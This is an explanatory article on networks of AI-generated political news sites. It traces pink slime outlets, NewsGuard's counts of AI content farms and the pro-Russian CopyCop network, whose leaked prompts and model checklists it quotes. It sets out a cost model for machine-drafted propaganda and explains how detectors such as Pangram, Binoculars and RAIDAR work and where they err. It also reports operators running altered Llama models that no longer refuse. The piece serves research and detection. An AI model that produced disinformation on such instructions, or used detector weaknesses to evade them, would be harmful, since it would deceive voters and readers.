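# Networks of AI-generated political news sites and how they are identified

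## What are AI-generated political news networks, and how did they develop?

An AI-generated political news network is a group of websites that look like ordinary news outlets, publish political articles written by a language model, and belong to a single operator who hides the connection. Some operators want to help a party, and some serve a foreign state. Many others only want advertising money and publish politics alongside celebrity gossip and health advice. The networks developed from imitation local newspapers, which US political interests have published since at least 2004, and from content farms, which are websites that publish huge numbers of cheap articles to sell advertising beside them.

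A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given an instruction (a prompt) and a press release or someone else's article, it produces a new article within seconds. A domain is the registered name in a web address, and one person can hold hundreds. Websites on different domains form a network if the same person or organisation, called the operator, runs them, whether or not the operator admits it. The funder is the person or organisation that pays for the sites or for what they publish. A template is anything the operator reuses from site to site with small changes, such as a page design, an article structure or a prompt.

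A news outlet's operator and funder can be different people, and readers may not know about either. *Pink Slime*, a compilation of studies by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes an early case. In 2004 a weekly called the Madison County Record appeared in Illinois, with Brian Timpone, a businessman and former journalist, as its publisher. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had created the paper as part of a campaign against lawyers who sue companies, but the paper did not disclose this. When a sister paper in Texas was criticised for the same omission in 2007, Timpone replied that the ownership did not matter because only the editorial page was pro-business and the news coverage was plain reporting.

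### Pink slime before language models

The term "pink slime" for such sites comes from criticism of Timpone's next company, Journatic, which he founded in 2006. It used software and hundreds of low-paid freelancers, some of them in the Philippines, to turn public records such as house sales, school test scores and crime reports into short local stories, which it sold to established newspapers. In 2012 a former employee, Ryan Zickgraf, described the operation on the radio programme This American Life and compared its output to the processed scrap meat used in hamburgers, which a whistleblower had named "pink slime". The Houston Chronicle then found at least 350 fake bylines in the Journatic stories on its own websites. Timpone acknowledged fake bylines at Blockshopper, a related property-news site, but said they helped Google News index the articles and protected the writers from harassment.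 Critics at the time worried about cheap labour and invented authors, but hardly at all about politics.

The definition has since come to include politics. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism now applies the term to print or digital content that imitates local news but whose main original contribution is partisan material or promoting someone's reputation, without disclosing its intent, authorship, ownership or funding. Software often writes much of it. The definition excludes openly partisan newspapers, whose readers know their politics, and clickbait sites, which aim to make money. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) uses a similar definition but also includes sites with ties to hostile governments. NewsGuard is a New York company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the ratings.

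The largest pink slime network came to light in October 2019, when the Lansing State Journal reported that a company called Metric Media owned about three dozen new "local" sites in Michigan. The Tow Center's first count, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), found at least 450 sites in 21 networks under five companies, with 189 of the sites belonging to Metric Media. The researchers linked the sites through shared servers and similar technical traces. They wrote that Timpone had some association with each of the five companies, but they could not establish whether he had any link to Bradley Cameron, who created the Metric Media Foundation.

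For two weeks from 26 November 2019, the researchers collected the stories published on the 189 Metric Media sites. They found more than 15,000 different stories, or more than 50,000 counting copies. Only about a hundred titles, under one per cent, had a human reporter's name on them. (The Tow Center's later compilation gives the same totals for all 450 sites.) Automated services and press releases supplied the rest, drawing on federal data or on data from a company that tracks petrol prices. A few pieces were closer to news, and some of these quoted officials, all Republican, who called the impeachment of Donald Trump a witch hunt or an abuse of power.

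Eight months later, Columbia Journalism Review's *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (2020) reported over 1,200 sites in the network, nearly three times the first count. More than 960 belonged to Metric Media, which had spread from ten states to every state except Illinois, where a related company already ran sites. Over 700 of the local sites had gone live in that election year. Their names combined a compass point, a place and a newspaper word, as in SW Oklahoma News or NE Ohio Times. More than 90 per cent of the stories came from public data sets or reworked other people's material, and one automated story ran on over 850 domains with different stock photographs.

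All of this happened more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The software of 2020 could fill a page about petrol prices because the prices arrived as data; an attack on a politician still needed a writer. Timpone told the researchers that his company Locality Labs, the renamed Journatic, turned public records into news for newspaper groups and start-ups. On his politics he had been frank earlier: "I'm a biased guy. I'm a Republican." (The Tow Center later traced money to the network from groups that do not name their donors.)

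Democrats had their own version by the 2022 midterm elections. In October of that year, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* described at least 51 sites in ten contested states, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald. The sites followed a similar template, mixing local news from other outlets and short write-ups on sports teams and attractions with stories slanted in favour of Democratic candidates. Their "About Us" pages named Local Report Inc., a company formed in 2021. Axios compared bylines and found that six writers from the American Independent, a Washington outlet launched by the Democratic operative David Brock, had each written for most or all of the sites.

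The American Independent's executive editor, Jessica McCreight, called the relationship a "co-publishing agreement" and would not say whether her organisation had editorial control. Local Report replied from a generic address, without a person's name, that it offered readers fact-based coverage of their communities. Axios established that the sites shared writers, but not who directed the coverage. Those writers were human, so pink slime and AI writing are not the same thing.

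### The arrival of AI content farms

ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The following April, NewsGuard's analysts searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service for phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse or fail, such as "as an AI language model". They then ran articles from the sites through GPTZero, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) reported 49 sites in seven languages that appeared to be entirely or mostly machine-written, some of them publishing hundreds of articles a day. This method finds only sites whose operators failed to remove such phrases, so 49 was a minimum.

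Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms* (2023) reports that Bloomberg independently reviewed the 49 sites and that none disclosed its use of chatbots. NewsGuard had written to the 29 that gave contact details. Two confirmed that they had used AI, two replied without answering the questions, eight had addresses that did not work, and 17 did not reply. After publication, someone from ScoopEarth, a celebrity-biography site in the group, got in touch to insist that people wrote all its articles.

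Later in May 2023 NewsGuard (2023) published a definition. It called such a site "Unreliable AI-Generated News"; the company's current name is AI content farm. A site qualifies if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
2. There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight, for example because chatbot error messages stand in numerous articles.
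3. The site's layout, name or other features could lead an average reader to assume that people write it.
4. The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists the same four criteria in its version of 17 March 2026. Five days earlier, NewsGuard's (2026) announcement of a new detection service listed only three, omitting the one about human oversight. A site whose editor carefully checks every AI draft but hides the use of AI from readers is therefore an AI content farm under the announcement but not under the tracker. The shorter list may suit the new method better, since software can analyze text but cannot detect whether anyone read it before publication.

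That method has two steps. Software from Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI detectors, flags news and information sites where a substantial portion of the text appears to be AI-generated. NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives. Neither the tracker nor the announcement gives a figure for "substantial". Because the analysts review only the sites that the software flags, this method misses any AI-generated site that the software fails to detect.

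NewsGuard's total has risen at every update. It was 125 on 19 May 2023 and 150 when NewsGuard opened its public tracker on 8 June. By December it had passed 600, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2023), which cited the Washington Post. In March 2026 it reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages, more than double the total a year earlier, and the company reported growth of 300 to 500 new sites a month. NewsGuard's list of its own reports, which runs to August 2026, gives a newer but undated figure of 3,749.

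It is harder to tell how fast the sites themselves are multiplying. NewsGuard's count slightly more than doubled to 3,006 in a year, an average increase of about 125 a month, well short of the announced 300. Operators may have sped up towards the end of that year, or NewsGuard may simply find sites faster with Pangram's software than analysts do by typing phrases into search engines. The newer figure of 3,749 does not settle the matter. NewsGuard would have reached it within about two and a half months at the announced pace, but if it dates from August, the count has grown by about 150 a month since March. NewsGuard also has an interest in a large number because it sells the list to advertisers and platforms, and it supplies the full set of domains only on request.

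A French count suggests that the true number is far higher. In early 2024, the journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving Google Alerts for news sites he had never heard of, and discovered that their reporters did not exist. By July 2026 he had identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, Jordaan (2026) reported in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. That is five times NewsGuard's March total across its 16 languages, though the two counts may define such sites differently. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, an average of dozens each.

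### Money, party and state

Commercial operators earn most of their money from programmatic advertising, in which automated systems place ads on web pages regardless of what the site is. In October 2025 an AI content farm called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. NewsGuard noted that Coca-Cola was not a sponsor, and the false story carried ads from Expedia, AT&T and several other large brands. The operators Manach describes translate or paraphrase real journalism so that their pages rank in AI search and in Google Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Others buy established sites. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI content mills, until it halted publication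 in September 2026 after an investigation by the technology site Futurism.

Domestic political operators, such as the people behind Metric Media and Local Report, want to influence voters or give campaigns seemingly independent coverage to quote. The 2022 sites did little to promote their own stories, but Axios found them in messages from the Democratic parties of Georgia and Michigan and from the party's Senate campaign committee. Foreign state influence operations use sites that look like local newspapers for the same purposes. NewsGuard ties 358 of the AI content farms in its March count to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that places false stories on imitations of local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

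Those 358 make up about 12 per cent of the 3,006, and they are the only political group with a number in the announcement. NewsGuard gives no breakdown by motive, but it says that advertising is the revenue model "in many cases", and the rest of its description (generic names, dozens of articles a day, claims about brands and celebrities) fits commercial operators best. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that most of the counted sites are commercial, and anyone who quotes 3,006 as the number of AI propaganda sites is misreading the figure.

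Some sites also mix political and financial motives. An AI content farm called CitizenWatchReport published the false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media then spread it. Ten years ago the operator of the Denver Guardian, a fake newspaper that carried a famous hoax about Hillary Clinton's emails, said he wanted to infiltrate and embarrass the far right, and he also earned advertising money from his sites.

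Counts of pink slime sites also combine sites with different motives, which has misled people about the trend. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) counted 1,202 such sites in the United States in November 2022, against 1,230 daily newspapers. In June 2024 there were 1,265 sites and 1,213 newspapers, and Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) found that 45 per cent of the sites were aimed at swing states. But the total reached 1,265 only after NewsGuard discovered 167 Russian disinformation sites, as TechNewsWorld's *‘Pink Slime’ Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web* explained. Their front man was John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. If the total includes all 167, the Russian sites account for the entire rise, and the other 1,098 sites are fewer than in 2022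 and fewer than the newspapers.

### What language models changed

Language models cut costs most for the stories that had been most expensive to produce. Journatic needed hundreds of editors and reporters, whom it paid about $12 an hour, sometimes less. One NewsGuard analyst set up a working AI content farm for $100, according to NewsGuard's *Watch Out*. Metric Media could already automate stories cheaply, but only on subjects available as data. A language model can rewrite any article on any subject, so political stories, which took human writers in 2019 and again in 2022, no longer need them.

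The wording of repeated stories also changed. When one story ran on 850 domains in 2020, searching for a single sentence from it could in principle have found many of the copies. A language model can reword a story for every site at almost no extra cost, and a search for matching sentences then finds nothing.

Journatic also used invented reporters, but they have become easier to produce in bulk. Sadeghi and Arvanitis found a site that listed "Alex" and "Tom" among its content creators, and a reverse image search showed that neither profile was authentic. Invented names make it harder to trace a site to the organization behind it. Axios could connect Local Report to the American Independent because six real people had signed their work.

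Many features of these networks predate ChatGPT, including generic mastheads, blank or evasive "About" pages and dependence on other people's reporting. Operators still have to register domains, rent servers and collect money from somebody, and using AI to write the articles does not make those steps any more secret.

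## How does one operator produce articles for many sites?

The operator copies news articles from elsewhere, has a language model rewrite them under standing instructions, and posts the results on many ready-made websites. Investigators know this process best from one network whose operators repeatedly published parts of their instructions to the model by mistake.

CopyCop is the network of fake news sites belonging to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. Some researchers use the two names interchangeably. In its May 2025 report, VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, uses Storm-1516 for the whole operation, including its staged videos and paid influencers, and CopyCop for the websites.

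*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the articles. It compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the CopyCop sites with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by human journalists at 12 press sources. Both sets date from 1 December 2024 to 1 December 2025. The Ouest-France newspaper group supplied the press articles and several of the researchers. It is not a neutral party, because the campaign had impersonated Ouest-France, but the CopyCop half of the data is public and can be checked. Sites were going offline while the team worked, so the corpus contains only what was still reachable and is not a random sample. All 84 sites have since shut down.

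### Collecting and rewriting

CopyCop makes its articles from other outlets' journalism. In its first months the network took stories from the BBC, Fox News, La Croix and TV5Monde, among others, according to Computing's *Russian network found using genAI to spread disinformation*. Recorded Future, an American security company whose research division, Insikt Group, has followed the network since spring 2024, reported that by June of that year CopyCop was also using stories from conservative American outlets and Russian state-affiliated media.

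Some evidence of how the articles are produced comes from prompt leaks, where part of the instructions to a model, or of its reply, is left in a published article by mistake. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reproduces several. In February 2025 one of the American sites published a paragraph of a model's reply saying that the user seems to want a text rewritten with all its details and formatted as JSON. JSON stores data in labelled fields, such as one for the headline and one for the body, so that a program can read it. Someone pasting articles into a website by hand wouldn't need that format, so the request suggests that a script sends each article to the model, splits the reply into its parts and posts them.

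John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff who registered the sites, showed a script in a French television interview that calls Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Recorded Future judges that the network very likely runs its own copies of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, in versions that other people have altered to stop them refusing requests. A rewriting test by Icard and colleagues fits that judgement, but fits models from the French company Mistral equally well. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russian news and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on.

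Altering a model in this way can make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this explains why the leaks are so frequent. The explanation is plausible, but the company did not test it.

Even the planted stories go through a language model. In June 2025 Silver City News, another of the American sites, published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian retaliation against Ukrainian cities. The article ended with a note that the rewrite was clear, concise and faithful to the key details of the original.

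### A checklist left in print

Icard and colleagues used another language model, Qwen, to search their whole corpus for leaks and give each suspicious article a single label. Qwen flagged at least one article on 50 of the 84 sites. In 81 articles, the model that wrote the text takes on a persona, usually an expert with over 30 years of experience. Another 42 are French texts with stray English. The remaining 115 include the writing model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article does not mention Macron.

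Together these make 238 articles, or 9 per cent of the corpus. The researchers did not check Qwen's classifications against human readers and call the figures approximate. Some of the English cases look doubtful. One of their examples, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also the stock text of a newsletter form for WordPress, the publishing software that the network uses, so it may not have come from a model. The 34 sites without a leak may be just as automated as the rest, because a model's reply leaves no trace if it contains only the article.

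The most informative leak appears at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell and Jeffrey Epstein, where the model listed ten instructions and noted how it had handled each one. Four concern the rewriting: isolate the article, put it into French, change the wording while keeping the substance and the people, and drop all mention of other media. For the last of these, the model noted that it had removed the names of Le Point, Britannica and others. Five others are political. The article has to condemn Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentions them, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. The tenth forbids writing about people the original does not mention.

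These instructions conflict when the source is about something else, as it is here. A model cannot add Zelensky and Putin to a story about Epstein without naming anyone new, yet its checklist marks both instructions as done. The checklist also lists a direct condemnation of Macron, but neither Macron nor France appears in the article, which the researchers print in full translation. The words cited as the condemnation, "We firmly oppose", come from a sentence that rejects conspiracy theories. The article hints at Jewish networks of influence, warns against such hints, and then praises Putin's clear-sightedness. The checklist is therefore good evidence of the operator's instructions but poor evidence of whether the model followed them.

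Icard and colleagues take the 115 leaked comments as confirmation that a fixed specification governed the whole corpus, but the comments do not quite prove that. The comment about Macron shows that his name reached the model more than once, which fits a standing instruction. But the expert with 30 years of experience appears mainly on a single site, in stories about data breaches and online scandals, which suggests that this site had its own prompt.

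### Do the articles follow the instructions?

If the same instructions shaped most of the articles, their effects should appear across the corpus. The researchers had measured the corpus's style separately, and then matched the measurements to the checklist.

| Instruction in the checklist | What the researchers measured | Human-written press | CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the article; change the wording | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | nearly 10% |
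| Leave out other media | Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership | Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| The same three instructions | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Dwell on France's economic problems | Negative tone through the article | lower, steady | higher, rising |
| Praise Putin | Not tested | – | – |
| Name nobody absent from the original | Not tested | – | – |

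The quotation score is the share of an article's sentences that contain a quotation. CopyCop's score is 0.11, so a typical CopyCop article of 14 sentences has one or two with a quotation, while a typical press article of 18 sentences has five or six. This is the clearest match with the checklist, since a model that has to remove mentions of other media will probably lose some of their interviews as well. But propaganda may quote less whoever writes it. In an earlier study, which the researchers cite, readers found adequate sources in 35 per cent of articles from a 2023 propaganda campaign and in 80 per cent of mainstream ones.

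The objectivity score is the share of factual markers among all the factual and opinion markers that software counts in a text. Factual markers are names, dates, figures and certain vague words that carry no opinion, while opinion markers are evaluative words and pronouns such as "we". A score of 0.74 means nearly three factual markers for every opinion marker, and 0.55 means slightly more than one. An order to condemn three targets would lower the score, but so would any rewrite that drops names and figures. The gap in subjectivity is small.

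The link between negative tone and the French economy is weaker still. The researchers cut each article into ten parts and estimated the tone of each. With one of their three models, CopyCop articles became more negative towards the end. They quote an article about thefts of expensive bicycles that ends by saying the government's neglect had made a critical economic situation worse. That ending follows the instruction, but the score measures negative tone on any subject.

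Sentence overlap is the weakest match. An instruction to change the wording should make an article differ from its source, but the researchers compared the finished articles only with each other, so their figure cannot show whether the model followed the instruction.

Two of the instructions, on praising Putin and on adding no new people, were not tested. Testing the second would require the source articles. The comparison also cannot isolate a single cause, because the two sets differ in several ways: machine against human writers, propaganda against ordinary news, and 84 sites against 12 sources. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the differences at least run in the direction expected from the checklist. That is fair for the quotations and the opinionated tone, but the leaks remain far stronger evidence that a machine wrote the articles.

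### From one text to hundreds of sites

After removing exact duplicates, the researchers still found that nearly one in ten of the articles on CopyCop's sites shares more than half its sentences with another. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), written before such campaigns were common, predicted that language models would make propaganda harder to discover, because copied-and-pasted text had often exposed earlier campaigns. The CopyCop findings only partly fit this prediction. About nine in ten articles share half their sentences or fewer, but the operators did not bother to vary the rest, and the leaks gave investigators a clue that older campaigns had not offered.

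The operators prepare the websites in bulk. According to VIGINUM, Dougan registered at least 84 domains on 10 May 2024 alone, and Recorded Future counted 120 registrations over three days. Recorded Future also found more than 1,000 invented author profiles on the network. By 25 March 2025, VIGINUM had linked 293 sites to the network, some of them no longer active.

That September, Recorded Future counted more than 300 sites set up in 2025, including 141 new ones that posed as French media. This total combines at least 200 new sites with 94 aimed at the German election of February 2025. VIGINUM found that the German sites were registered between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, so some of the 94 probably date from 2024. Both counts include German sites, so adding them together would overstate the network's size.

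The operators disguise some sites more carefully than others. VIGINUM found that they almost always use a different WordPress template for each site, probably to hinder detection, and that some sites borrow the names of defunct local newspapers. But several sites in a group posing as a fact-checking organisation kept the template's placeholder name, "The World Times". Those sites publish in languages that include Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian. A model does the translating, so reaching a new audience takes little extra work. Since March 2025 the operators have also placed copies of some French sites at addresses belonging to other sites, so that the content stays online if a site loses its own domain.

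Most of this material serves to make the sites look like real news outlets. According to Recorded Future, the sites have two functions. They publish large amounts of rewritten news, and they occasionally carry a fabricated story about a political leader. The operators registered 35 American sites on a single day in January 2025. When Recorded Future reported on them that September, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media, and the other 29 were only republishing rewritten news. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* similarly describes the mass of AI content as a way for the sites to pass as legitimate.

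The planted stories take more work. VIGINUM analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025 and believes that more than half used hired amateurs as narrators or supposed whistleblowers. In at least 18 of the 77, the story appeared first on CopyCop's sites or accounts. In most of the others, the sites repeated it later, embedding the video and citing a foreign outlet that had already published it, often for payment. The sites can all repeat a story at once. When the operation accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexual assault, more than a hundred domains published the story.

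### Who runs CopyCop

When the New York Times described a group of Dougan's sites in 2024, he replied that he was a US citizen who owned the domains, and that they were not part of a Russian influence operation (Recorded Future, 2024). The dispute is therefore about who directs and pays for his work.

On that question the published judgements differ in strength:

- VIGINUM confirms that Dougan takes part in Storm-1516 and holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the sites. It found close links between him and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, but could not confirm that the think tank itself was directly involved. It describes coordination by a Russian intelligence service only as a possibility.
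- The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) went further on the day that VIGINUM published, describing Storm-1516 as created by Russia.
- Recorded Future considers it very likely that Dougan runs the sites with support from the think tank and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.
- The US Treasury sanctioned the think tank in December 2024 for directing and subsidising deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in that year's presidential election.

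Much of the evidence for the GRU's involvement comes from documents that the Washington Post obtained from a European intelligence service. In VIGINUM's summary, Western hosting companies blocked several of Dougan's older domains in early 2024, and he may then have turned to the think tank and the GRU for a server to host the sites and the AI tools. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that Microsoft instead considers the operation a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" of the 2016 US election. The two accounts are compatible, because former staff of one organisation can work for the other.

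The evidence about who funded Dougan improved in November 2026, when hackers published data from his devices. The German newsroom CORRECTIV and the Russian outlet The Insider examined the data. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that it confirms the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's activity, and that it includes his messages with an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky. The hackers could have added forgeries to the stolen files, but the files agree with what the Treasury had alleged two years earlier.

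Earlier exposures, such as the Treasury's sanctions and VIGINUM's report, had not stopped Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the operation was trying to undermine confidence in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. Microsoft counted over 1,000 AI-generated videos from the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*.

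### Why machine drafting pays

In 2023 it was still unclear whether language models would save propagandists money, because human trolls were cheap to hire and someone would have to check what a model wrote. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) addressed the question with a simple cost comparison.

Suppose that a worker reviews drafts α times as fast as he or she writes from scratch, and that a fraction p of the drafts is usable. The worker then has to review 1/p drafts, on average, to get one worth publishing. Machine drafting is cheaper when

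α > 1/p

Suppose a worker can write two articles or review ten drafts an hour, so α is 5, and half of the model's drafts are usable, so 1/p is 2. Since 5 exceeds 2, using the model saves labour. Writing an article takes 30 minutes, while getting a usable one from the model means reviewing two drafts on average, which takes 12 minutes, or 60 per cent less time. The model would stop saving labour only if no more than one draft in five were usable.

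This short version ignores the cost of generating the drafts. The full condition adds a cost c for each draft, with w for the hourly wage and L for the number of articles a person writes in an hour:

(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L

At a wage of $5 an hour, the human-written article in the example costs $2.50, and the machine-drafted one costs $1.00 plus the cost of generating the text. Musser's highest estimate for generation was 2.4 cents for a post of about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, a draft of 250 tokens, the average length in the French corpus, costs 15 cents. Each usable article takes two drafts, so the total is $1.30, about half the cost of the human-written article.

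Musser used reported wages and quotas from Russian troll operations and a wide range of guesses for α. On average, a model broke even when about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and a highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent. The calculation covered short social media posts, but the same reasoning applies to articles. It left out the cost of accounts, websites and distribution, which can exceed the cost of writing.

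Two of the paper's other results fit what CopyCop later did. The paper found that when a company detects propagandists using its online model and cuts them off, this does little to hinder them if they can download one that is nearly as good. CopyCop runs downloaded models on its own server. The paper also concluded that even states would gain little by training a model specially for propaganda, and CopyCop's operators appear to have used ready-made versions of Llama, whatever Dougan hoped to do with the TASS articles.

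However, the comparison assumes that somebody reads the drafts. Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, except where the quality of individual posts hardly mattered. An article that opens with the model's own ten-point checklist very likely had no reviewer. Without one, the only running cost of the text is generating it, which was at most 2.4 cents a post in the 2023 estimates, compared with an average of 44 cents for a human writer. The operators publish the bad drafts along with the good ones, which does little harm to sites that exist mostly for show, at least until an investigator reads the articles.

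## How is a single article recognised as machine-written?

A leftover checklist is enough to show that an article was machine-written, but about nine in ten of the CopyCop articles in the French corpus had no leak. For those, an investigator has only the text and, usually, detection software. A detector's false positive rate is the fraction of human-written texts it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the fraction of machine-written texts it misses. One rate can be very low while the other is high.

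### Pangram, a trained classifier

NewsGuard now finds AI content farms using Pangram's software, a neural network trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Emi and Spero (2024), of Pangram, describe the training in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. The human examples come from a pool of about 28 million documents, all from 2021 or earlier. A language model writes the machine examples, each a "mirror" of a human text with the same topic and similar length. For a 120-word, four-star review of a café, the prompt asks for a four-star review of that café in about 120 words. Without this matching, the classifier could learn a model's usual subjects or text length instead of its way of writing.

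Mirroring all 28 million documents would be too expensive, and most pairs would add nothing to the training because the classifier soon learns to tell the easy ones apart. The company therefore trains a first version on a small sample and runs it on the remaining human-written documents. It then collects the texts wrongly classified as machine-written, has a model write mirrors of them, adds both to the training set and trains again, repeating the process for as long as the results improve. On human news articles kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 0.55 per cent to 0.001 per cent, or one article in 100,000.

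Pangram does not judge a long text in one go. It cuts the text into segments, scores each one and then combines the scores into a label. In the version that most of the studies below used, an article came out as human, AI-generated or mixed, and "mixed" meant that some segments looked human and others machine-written. Since version 3, each segment (or "window") gets one of four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. A researcher who wants one number for a whole text has to combine them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses this formula:

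P = 100 × (windows not labelled human) / (all windows)

An article with two of its ten windows flagged has a P of 20. A lightly assisted window counts as much as a fully generated one, so a P of 100 does not mean that a model wrote every word.

### Binoculars, a ratio of two surprises

Binoculars needs no labelled examples. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, take two ready-made language models and measure how predictable the text is to them. A language model reads a text one token at a time and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

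log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

A text's log perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a language model gave each token. If that probability were 0.5 for every token, the log perplexity would be 0.69; if it were 0.2, it would be 1.61. Machine-written text usually scores lower than human text, because language models mostly pick likely words.

Log perplexity alone is a poor detector, because it also depends on the subject. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector sees the answer without the request, and in that situation "capybara" near "black holes" is so improbable that the text looks human. The remedy is to measure how much surprise the subject would cause whoever wrote about it. Log cross-perplexity does this by averaging model 1's surprise over the tokens that model 2 considers likely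 at each position:

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₂(v) log p₁(v)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and both probabilities are the ones for position i. The Binoculars score is the ratio:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

(The paper's general formula has the two models the other way round. This is the order that its text describes and its tests use.)

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. Human text averages about 1, and Hans and colleagues classify anything below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara passage scored 0.73. The method used two small open models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-following version, yet it caught over 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging only 0.01 per cent of human ones. It did worse in languages that are rare in the models' training data, such as Urdu, where it seldom flagged human text but often classified machine text as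 human. If it classified one of CopyCop's Swahili pages as human-written, that would therefore be very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### RAIDAR, a rewriting test

A language model that rewrites a text changes less of it if a model wrote it in the first place. Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *Raidar*, built a detector on this tendency. The likely reason is that machine-written text already uses the wording that a model would choose. The method asks a model to rewrite the text and compares the two versions by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, a number known as the Levenshtein distance. The similarity score is

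similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer version

If two 1,000-character versions differ by 200 such changes, their similarity is 0.8. RAIDAR needs only a model's output, not its internal probabilities.

Icard and colleagues used RAIDAR to investigate which model wrote the CopyCop articles. Recorded Future had named three likely candidates: Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two altered versions of Llama 3. The researchers reasoned that if one of these models wrote the articles, the three should change them less than human-written press articles when rewriting them. For comparison, they added Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Zephyr (which is built on Mistral), four models that nobody suspected. Each of the seven models rewrote the articles in both corpora with seven different prompts, and the researchers averaged the similarity scores.

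| Model | Suspected beforehand? | Changed CopyCop articles less than the press? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | yes |
| Dolphin (altered Llama 3) | yes | yes |
| Lexi (altered Llama 3) | yes | yes |
| Mistral | no | yes, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr (built on Mistral) | no | yes |
| Qwen | no | no significant difference |
| Gemma | no | no, it changed them more |

The results for all three suspected models matched the predictions, so they are compatible with Recorded Future's judgement. They do not single out Llama 3, because Mistral, included as a control, showed the largest gap. Icard and colleagues conclude that the Llama 3 family was probably involved and the Mistral family possibly. They interpret the pattern as a signal shared by related models, so the test might have given much the same result if only a Mistral model had written the articles.

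The gap is also small, with the corpus an article came from explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in average score between articles. Across some 5,000 articles this is far more than chance would produce, but it would be of little use for judging any single article. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with authorship, since the press articles are longer and quote more, and either could affect how much a model rewrites. The researchers could also rank only the models they chose to test, each of which took an average of 95.5 hours of computing on a graphics processor. The result is weak evidence for a model family on its own, but it is somewhat stronger because it is consistent with Dougan's televised script, which called a program for running downloaded models.

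### How often detectors are wrong

Most published error rates come from the companies that sell the detectors, or from tests on curated collections of texts. Detectors performed worse in two comparisons that used articles from real websites, though both comparisons need careful reading.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) audits 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers. Two of the researchers, Emi and Spero, are from Pangram, whose detector labelled the articles. To check those labels, the team ran 500 articles that Pangram had called AI-generated and 500 that it had called human through GPTZero, the detector NewsGuard used in 2023. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" results as AI.

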